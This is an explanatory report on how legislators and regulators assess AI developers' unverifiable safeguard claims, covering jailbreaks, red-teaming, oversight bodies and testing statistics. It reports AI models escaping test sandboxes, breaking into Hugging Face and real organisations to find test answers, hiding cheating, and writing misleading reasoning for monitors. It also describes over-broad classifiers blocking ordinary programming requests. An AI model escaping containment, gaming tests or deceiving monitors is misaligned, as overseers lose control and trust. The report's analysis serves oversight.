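# How policymakers assess AI developers' claims about safeguards they cannot verify

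## Safeguards, the claims made for them, and the officials who judge them

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives typed questions about explosives, attacks and kidnapping into AI models whose refusals had been removed, and the models answered. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security, ran the session. The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own products have built-in refusals, gave a House committee's staff separate classified briefings on their newest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A legislator who followed both events closely still could not have told how well the built-in refusals hold up against a person determined to get past them.

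Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell access to models that write, program and answer technical questions, and some of these abilities can help people build weapons or break into computers. The companies therefore add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. An assurance is a developer's statement, to officials or the public, that a safeguard exists, works or will be improved. Officials rely on assurances because most of the supporting evidence, including test logs and the filters themselves, stays inside the company.

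The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, wrote in *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. Anthropic likewise thinks it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant. The useful questions are therefore how often a safeguard fails and how much work it takes to make it fail.

### Four layers, and what gets past them

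A chatbot on a company's own website usually has several layers of safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about returning its model Claude Fable 5 to the market, Anthropic calls this "defense in depth" and concedes that no single mechanism gives perfect protection.

In the innermost layer, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This layer misses whatever the model fails to recognise as dangerous, and GAO's 2025 briefing traces misuse to generative AI's difficulty telling harmless requests from malicious ones. Products also differ in how often they refuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots from accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight were willing to help plan violent attacks, while Claude and Snapchat's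 My AI refused most of the time.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers during the conversation and block those they classify as harmful. They too miss things, and users can sometimes trick them. To compensate, Anthropic uses what it calls a safety margin, setting the classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. As a result, the classifiers block more ordinary programming questions from legitimate users, which go to a less capable model instead.

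In monitoring, staff and software review past usage for patterns of abuse. This can expose a campaign that no single message would reveal, but the model may have already answered by then. Someone also has to act on the findings. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a lawsuit alleging that around a dozen OpenAI employees saw an imminent threat in one user's posts and recommended alerting Canadian police, and that the company's leadership declined. OpenAI replied that the activity did not meet its internal threshold for a referral. If the allegation is right, the safeguard failed because leadership decided not to alert the police, even though monitoring had detected the user.

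The last layer is account enforcement, in which the company restricts, suspends or bans a user's account. The person may still be able to use another account, and enforcement cannot take back what the first account has already received. When GAO reviewed developers' practices in October 2024, companies described both monitoring and bans to its staff. GAO reported these descriptions and noted that it had not evaluated whether the measures worked.

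Stacking safeguards helps most when the layers fail on different requests. If disguised requests that fool the model also fool the classifier, two layers give little more protection than one. An official cannot tell from the number of layers whether a company's safeguards fail on the same requests.

### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. The word covers findings of very different severity, so a headline that somebody has "jailbroken" a model doesn't show how serious the finding is. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. Anthropic is most worried about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviours with one method. The company also describes minor cases, in which a user gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked under its own rules but that is unlikely to hurt anyone because it lies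 within the safety margin.

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Developers do it before release, often with outside specialists in weapons or computer security. Several told GAO in 2024 that they test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Experts GAO consulted cautioned that red-teaming does not always find weaknesses, and that the weaknesses it finds are not always fixed.

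### Hosted products and altered models

With a hosted product, the model's files stay on the company's servers. Every request passes through the company's systems, so the company can filter and log requests, cut off users, and change a classifier for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the files. Of the four layers, only the trained refusals come with the files, and a user with the right tools can remove them. Officials have called a model altered this way "abliterated".

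NCITE's researchers asked two models, one with its protections intact and one altered, for a plan to attack the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary in Washington. The first declined, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions, according to a Politico article reproduced in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) surveyed 8,608 online repositories of altered models and tested 20 representative models on unsafe prompts. The altered models complied with far more of the prompts than unmodified ones did, but even the unmodified models complied with 19.2% on average.

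Some people want these models for openly malicious purposes. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, carried a report that a user in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. But an assurance about ChatGPT or Claude is not evidence about an altered open-weight model, and a session with altered models does not test any company's hosted safeguards. Legislators who confuse the two will either blame a company for a product it does not make or assume that its safeguards also cover altered models.

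### Six kinds of claim

Developers' assurances fall into six kinds, and they differ a good deal in what it would take to show them false.

The weakest claim a developer can make about a safeguard is that it exists. One developer told GAO in 2024 that its safety architecture included continuing red-teaming, blocks on abusive prompts and bans for abusive users. An outsider can confirm a block by sending a request that should trigger it. Monitoring is harder to confirm because the user sees nothing until they are suspended, so the evidence has to come from company records. GAO's later covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok shows that a safeguard's existence alone is little evidence that it works. *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's report on the test, records that the safeguards of all four triggered and that GAO got around all four.

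A claim that a safeguard works at a stated rate is much more useful, provided the developer also states how many attempts the rate is based on. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one reported jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". To judge that claim, an official would need to know how many attempts the company made, how much they varied and what counted as a block. Even if a tester sees no failures, it takes about 300 independent attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%. An attacker can also get past a safeguard with a high block rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that what gets through may lack the detail to help an attacker, which may well be true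 but needs separate evidence. An independent tester could confirm or refute both claims by making fresh attempts, including close variants of the original technique.

Developers also compare their safeguards with earlier ones. Anthropic said that it launched Fable 5 with "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied to a model". To check such a claim, policymakers can ask for a trial of the old and new systems against the same attacks, carried out with equal time and skill. If the new system does no better, the claim fails. Companies sometimes offer much weaker evidence. GAO found a developer's research paper that compared two versions of a model on a single malicious prompt, which the current version caught and the previous version had let through. Even a true comparison doesn't show that a safeguard meets a minimum standard, because it can be better than a weak predecessor and still be weak.

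Testing can support a claim that a safeguard has no flaw but cannot prove it, while a single counterexample would refute it. For example, Anthropic stated on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. How strongly this suggests that none exists depends on who searched, for how long and with what access to the system. The statement could also be true on the day a company briefs a committee and out of date a week later, without anyone having misled the committee.

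A developer may instead make claims about its process. OpenAI has described how a team from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) searched for universal jailbreaks in its biosecurity safeguards. The company gave the testers its internal policy guidance and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and it switched off selected protections so that they could probe parts of the system separately. The testers and dated records can confirm this account, and a missing test or an undisclosed restriction would refute it. An official should still ask for the results, since a company can follow a good process and still have a weak safeguard.

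The sixth kind is the promise that a fault will be fixed. *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on GAO's summary, reports that after GAO's covert test, company officials generally said they would keep improving safety. Because that promise names no fault and sets no date, no later event could show that a company had broken it. Anthropic made a promise in June 2026 that is easier to check. It said that for the most severe class of jailbreak, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. A log of when Anthropic confirmed the severity and when it began deployment would show whether it kept that promise, and retesting the repaired fault would show whether the repair worked.

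### What each official body can compel, test or ask for

Committees of the US Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses, but they have no laboratory, and their contact with developers in spring 2026 was mostly friendly. In May, Anthropic's executives gave the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). The committee's chairman had opened a formal investigation in April, jointly with the House's China committee, but it concerned the risk from Chinese-developed models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

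The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates on Congress's behalf and can test any product that ordinary customers can use, without warning the developer. It has had to rely on companies' cooperation to examine their internal processes. GAO wrote in 2024 that it could not evaluate how developers curate training data to follow their own safety policies, because they would not give it the details.

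The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most of the executive branch's testing of commercial models, under agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets it measure what the models can do, but tests of those versions cannot establish whether the safeguards on the public versions work.

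The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) added a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order also states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) nonetheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework when he wrote in October. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* cites a Reuters report that the testing excludes open-weight models.

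The Department of Homeland Security helps design the framework through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and funds research such as NCITE's. The order requires the department to issue binding directives on cyber defence, but these bind civilian federal agencies, not developers. The government can compel developers through export controls, which it applied to Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic responded by suspending the model for every user.

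UK AISI has deep technical access but no power to compel it. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that the institute judged a serious risk for weapons of mass destruction. The minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), cited procurement law, legislation on chemical and biological incidents, and the institute's partnerships with the companies, but named no power to block a release. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models by April, though the government declines to provide ongoing updates on which ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that can compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). As of August, ministers had not ruled out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK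 Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the fullest set of legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If a provider's information falls short or a systemic risk needs investigating, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also demand that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the law. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a formal request.

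It is less certain that the office has the staff to ask such questions and check the answers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a report from the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

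## How company assurances reach legislators and officials

Most of what legislators and officials hear about safeguards comes from the developers, through private briefings, lobbying meetings, replies to letters, testimony and published reports. They also hear from employees who doubt their company's account. These channels differ in what written record they leave and in who can ask follow-up questions.

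| Channel | Who speaks | Written record | Penalty for a false statement | Who can follow up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Company specialists and policy staff | Notes, often secret | Possible, in a committee's investigation or review | The staff or members in the room |
| Lobbying meeting | Executives and lobbyists | Filings on topics and spending | Unlikely | The legislator who took the meeting |
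| Reply to a letter | The company | Questions and answers in full | Possible, in a committee's investigation or review | The signers, though only a committee can subpoena |
| Sworn testimony | A named witness | Transcript and usually video | Yes, including for perjury | Members, at once and afterwards |
| Published report | The company | The report itself | Possible, under laws on deceptive practices | Any reader, though the company need not reply |
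| Staff warning | Current or former employees, often anonymous | A news story, post or formal complaint | Rare; the employee more often risks dismissal | Journalists, and legislators if the employee comes forward |

### Briefings behind closed doors

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. The companies had release decisions to explain. Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. Public knowledge of the briefings' content comes mainly from a committee aide, who told Axios that they also covered the security of critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week.

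In a classified briefing, a company can describe an unreleased model or a working attack that it could not responsibly publish, and staff can interrupt with questions. But staff cannot take a classified claim to an outside expert who lacks clearance, and legislators cannot quote it back to the company in public. If the claim turns out to be false, a prosecutor would need a reliable record of what the company said. OpenAI and Anthropic had separate sessions, so neither could challenge the other's account.

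A closed meeting can include critics. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a private forum on AI with technology executives, researchers and campaigners. According to press accounts, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, told the senators that his group had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and obtained instructions for making a biological weapon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that people could find such information online. He was now claiming only that the safeguards' failure did little harm. The senators could not judge that claim without a comparison between people using the model and people using only a search engine, which nobody in the room could produce.

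### Lobbying meetings

In lobbying meetings, companies usually pair an assurance with a request. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged lawmakers in June 2026 to fund testing by the Commerce Department and to reject a requirement that the government approve models before release. He returned in late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Senator Mark Warner among those he was due to see. The conversations covered the breach, the company's new models and future regulation (*Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident*, The American Bazaar, 2026), so Altman was explaining the breach to the same people he hoped to persuade about regulation.

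Federal filings show which topics a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not what its executives promised. A legislator can still compare a company's public position with what its lobbyists ask for. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, did this in September 2026, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Opposing an audit law makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a company's safeguards are weak, but it doesn't show that they are, since the company may object to the cost or the choice of auditor.

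### Letters with numbered questions

A letter puts the question on record, so an evasive answer is easier to spot. In April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent identical letters to nine companies, with nine questions to answer by 20 May. They asked how each company vets employees with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and how many of those can access the weights, the files that make up a trained model. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* reports that they also asked what help from Congress would be useful. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*, they asked each company to explain how it would notify the government of a security threat.

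Those letters were about theft, not misuse, but a company can't apply its classifiers and monitoring to stolen weights, just as it can't with open ones. The questions were also well chosen, because asking how many people have access calls for a number that someone can check against personnel records, whereas a company can answer "are your safeguards strong?" with general reassurance.

The House Democrats' letters of August 2026 followed more alarming events. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity test run with their safeguards lowered. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had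 broken into three real organisations during tests run by an outside evaluator, Irregular. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected. UK AISI found similar behaviour in its own cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

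Neither company was running its full public safeguards, so the break-outs mainly bear on whether the companies can contain and monitor their own models.

Twenty-nine House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter on 10 August with 23 questions and a request to publish its logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked whether the models had the same safety training as the public versions, whether the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required were in place before the test, and on what basis the company could say that no comparable incident remained undiscovered. They also asked about a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests.

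Twenty-two members sent Anthropic 17 questions the same day (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In one, they cited the company's own research to challenge its explanation of the incidents. Anthropic had classed them as operational failures on the grounds that the models believed the internet they had reached was simulated. The evidence for that belief appeared to be the models' written reasoning, but Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether the company had checked its explanation in any other way, such as by examining the models' internal activity or repeating the runs under changed conditions.

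Anthropic answered on the deadline of 24 August and OpenAI a week late, but neither released the logs. OpenAI referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports and assessments by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) called this insufficient and listed what was still missing, including how many times models had gained unauthorised access to the internet and any account of the disconnected monitoring. He also complained that the outside investigators had received only six days of supervised access. The published material had still given him useful details, including that agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May and that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July while the evaluations went on.

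Anthropic replied that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents", which is the kind of assurance officials find hardest to assess. Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim without the logs. He was right, but the logs alone would not be enough, because they record what the models did without the safeguards. A tester would also have to run the same tasks with the safeguards on and see whether they intervened.

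The reply did contain damaging facts. The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but Casar said it had not made clear which period or models they covered, or whether it could now say there were only three incidents. OpenAI had disclosed that one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May but did not escalate it, so Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen similar warning signs.

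Rep. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September but had no way to enforce it. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) announces no consequence for missing the deadline. A letter from individual members also has less legal weight than one sent as part of a committee's investigation.

Senators also wrote to OpenAI. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, sent seven questions on 9 September, including whether the company had denied the outside investigators any information they requested. The next day Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the behaviour was detected, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging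 Face incident*. ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) that OpenAI's spokesman responded by pointing to the company's "extensive investigation" and its published report.

### Hearings

The House Democrats also wanted hearings, because an executive under oath has to answer in person and a member who hears an evasion can ask again at once. On 10 August, 19 of them asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange open sessions with Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Johnson's spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk's requests for comment. As the minority party, the Democrats could not schedule the hearings themselves. In *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, Stanciuc (2026) describes Johnson as the only person who could put the executives under oath.

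Hawley's Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators instead heard about OpenAI's failure from outsiders. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. He said the agents had also spent days trying to hide their cheating.

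This testimony was more specific than most company statements, and it came from a witness with no product to sell. But METR had depended on OpenAI for its information, so Painter could not speak about records the company had not shown his group. The hearing also took place a day before OpenAI's written answers to Hawley were due, so senators could not count on having them during questioning. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the wider problem that many incidents may never become public, which would leave legislators unable to ask about them.

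### Published reports and voluntary pledges

Public documents have the advantage that critics and rival companies can read them too. They sometimes contain admissions that no legislator had thought to ask for. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in some settings where the model operates a computer. The models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In August the company described "Model 2", an unreleased system that it was using heavily for its own work. "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally," it wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This statement describes the company's current plans and does not commit it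 to keeping them.

The company also decides what goes into such a report, which matters most for models that nobody outside the company can use. After the July break-outs, Senator Banks asked the Treasury secretary to consider ways for the government to see more of these systems (Office of Sen. Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). However, a company's published admissions can prompt legislators to question it through other channels. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors, and within a week Blumenthal asked why the company had released it anyway.

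Some assurances are public pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on the systems' capabilities and limitations. The pledges gave officials written commitments to hold the companies to, but set no standard for passing the tests and no penalty for skipping them.

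Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The decision led to fears in the UK that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. Such a refusal leaves British officials more dependent on what the company and the Americans tell them, though it does not show that the model is unsafe.

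### Warnings from staff

Employees can contradict their company's account. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Lawmakers took notice, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes one House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". But Coxon's claim was a judgement about priorities, not a test result, so legislators could not use it to determine whether a particular classifier works.

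A broader warning came on 24 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

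In the same article, OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Both the replies and the employees' warnings could be true, because the companies were describing their policies while the employees were describing what the models did in tests.

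The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was relaying one person's grievance. But the sources were anonymous, discussed unreleased models, and gave legislators no test logs or failure rates. Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that leading Democrats were calling for new restrictions by the next day.

To learn more, legislators need employees willing to talk, and whistleblower law protects those employees from only some of the risks. In October, twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI over safety researchers it had fired. They asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue the company's pause on a model until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

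### How legislators weigh what they are told

Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told Axios that meetings with companies help ensure "Congress is asking the right questions". This is a modest and sensible use of a briefing, since a company can alert legislators to a risk they had missed even if they don't accept its account of how well it has dealt with that risk. After the July break-outs, Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, similarly asked OpenAI for a briefing and said they wanted to work with industry to understand the limits of guardrails. In their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they also noted that the same guardrails can stop network defenders from using a model to investigate an attack, a difficulty that critics of the companies often overlook.

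Other legislators want a way to check companies' claims. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, and Blumenthal has a bill that would require independent audits. A bill requiring security audits for the most powerful models had not moved forward by August, when The Jerusalem Post reported President Trump's complaint that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". Hawley would rely more on liability, making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. This would give companies a reason to be careful without requiring Congress to judge each safeguard in advance, but compensation would come only after the harm. A Democratic and a Republican senator at his hearing worried that slowing down would let China get ahead.

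Some legislators doubt Congress as much as they doubt the companies. At a roundtable in April, Maxwell Frost, a House Democrat, said, "I don't have faith in this institution," meaning that he did not expect Congress to put sensible guardrails in place. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told the members that voters were relying on them, not companies, for protection, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

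There are still good reasons to take the companies seriously. They know their systems better than anyone else does, and they have reported failures that embarrassed them. Anthropic's disclosure in July showed more candour than OpenAI's, because Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for longer. Hugging Face had announced its breach five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility, whereas the organisations that Claude broke into were, in the House members' word, "unsuspecting". But Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, so until late July it could have told Congress in good faith that it knew of none.

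## Why outsiders struggle to verify a safeguard claim

A legislator who doubts a company's claim that nobody can bypass its safeguard could ask someone to try. A successful attack would disprove the claim, but a failed one would not prove it, because a more skilled attacker, or the same one with another week, might have succeeded.

Careful developers avoid claiming that no universal jailbreak exists. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic predicted that somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Officials therefore tend to hear the weaker claim that many people have tried to find one and nobody has succeeded yet.

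Even a successful bypass settles whether a safeguard can be beaten only if both sides accept that it happened. Eduard Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek on a researcher who said he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic examined his examples and replied that some outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that a wider review of recent usage had found no successful bypass. Outsiders can check whether the information is public, but they can't check the usage review because Anthropic holds the logs.

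### What 1,000 hours without a find can show

Failed attacks are still some evidence that a safeguard works, and a short calculation shows how much. If attackers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, and we divide T hours of testing into n very short intervals, the chance of finding one in any given interval is about rT/n. The chance of finding none in all T hours is therefore about (1 − rT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rT) as the intervals shrink.

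If a test of T hours finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate of finds, r, is the rate at which a test of that length would find nothing only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/T finds per hour.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a competition that pays people for finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, which is roughly how most outsiders would have heard the result. At 95% confidence, finding none in 1,000 hours is still consistent with a rate as high as 0.003 finds per hour, or one every 333 hours. At that rate, 50 people working full-time for a year, or about 100,000 hours in total, would find 300.

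The true rate could be far below this upper bound, even zero. But the bound is high for a product with very many users. If the true rate were 0.003 per hour, the next 1,000 hours of attack would have a 95% chance of producing at least one universal jailbreak, which others could use if its finder published it. To lower the bound to one expected universal jailbreak per 100,000 hours, testers would need 300,000 hours without finding one.

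Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report released at launch, makes the result look weaker still. The company estimated the 1,000 hours from about 100,000 attempts rather than timing them, and it gives the figure only as an order of magnitude. If the true total was 500 hours, the bound doubles. The estimate also implies an average of 36 seconds per attempt, which suggests many quick tries and few sustained campaigns.

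The public competition tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. The two systems were not identical, because one component, a probe that checks the model's internal activity for signs of a dangerous request, has to be trained separately for each model. A smaller private competition used Fable 5 and received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. By the same arithmetic, the ceiling on the success rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15% per submission.

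Participants in the public competition found two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks with legitimate as well as harmful uses. The claim about universal jailbreaks was therefore accurate, but someone who heard only the headline might have assumed that every jailbreak attempt had failed.

Both of the calculation's assumptions are doubtful here. The rate at which people find flaws is unlikely to stay constant. It can rise as attackers build on one another's partial successes and as better AI models help search for flaws, and it can fall if the company fixes the easy flaws first.

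The other assumption is that the testers were as capable as real attackers. Anthropic lists several handicaps. The testers had no programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation once a classifier blocked them. Identity checks and a short schedule kept the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself low. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might face none of these limits. But most would-be misusers are less skilled than people who enter jailbreaking competitions, so the bound may be too pessimistic about them.

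### Changing versions and special configurations

A test result applies to the system tested, and developers change their systems often. Anthropic describes its results for Fable 5's refusals as "a point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026" because it updates classifiers and standing instructions on a different schedule from the models. It has also said that the classifiers might change in response to feedback.

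Anthropic originally designed Fable 5 with an invisible safeguard to stop rival developers from using the model to build their own. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company would have altered requests and weakened the answers without telling users, but dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a hostile reaction. Under the original design, a tester who received a poor answer could not have told whether a safeguard had weakened it or the model had done badly.

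Fable 5 had a new filter when it returned from a two-week suspension, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* describes. The launch tests in June had not covered the filter.

On 1 September Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, which lets ordinary users search source code for vulnerabilities. In June the company had claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of "a critical severity jailbreak". "Critical" is the top level of a scale that Anthropic had proposed. A technique that worked on many tasks but gave attackers little they didn't already have could score below that, so the September statement could be true even if the June one no longer was. An official who compares assurances over time therefore has to compare their exact wording.

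An update can also defeat an attack, or fail to, without anyone noticing. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, had a method that worked against an earlier version of the safeguards. It spent five days adapting the method to the launch version, then used it to make Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards much like Fable 5's, exploit a flaw in Firefox. The update had delayed the attack by five days, which is useful, but it had not removed the weakness.

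The same model can be safer in one product than in another on the same day. Anthropic sent Fable 5 harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas. Through the programming interface, with no standing instructions, about 3.1% of its answers gave some harmful help, compared with about 1.5% on the company's own website. An official who hears a single percentage should ask which product it describes.

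Like CAISI, UK AISI has tested models with their safeguards lowered. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes its review of 122 test runs across seven models, with internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off. These runs produced the 19 unsanctioned actions. Because the filters were off, the runs don't show how well the filters in the public versions work.

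### Evidence that outsiders don't get to see

Publishing a successful attack helps other attackers, so testers usually share the details only with the company. In May 2026, a New York Times reporter watched UK AISI's red team extract a recipe for a lethal mixture from an AI system. The Times agreed to withhold the system's name for safety reasons, according to The Star's reprint of the report, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That decision may well have been right, but it meant that a legislator who read the story could not tell which company to question.

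Governments withhold evidence from companies too. When US officials ordered restrictions on Fable 5 in June, their letter contained no specifics, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak that prompted the order.

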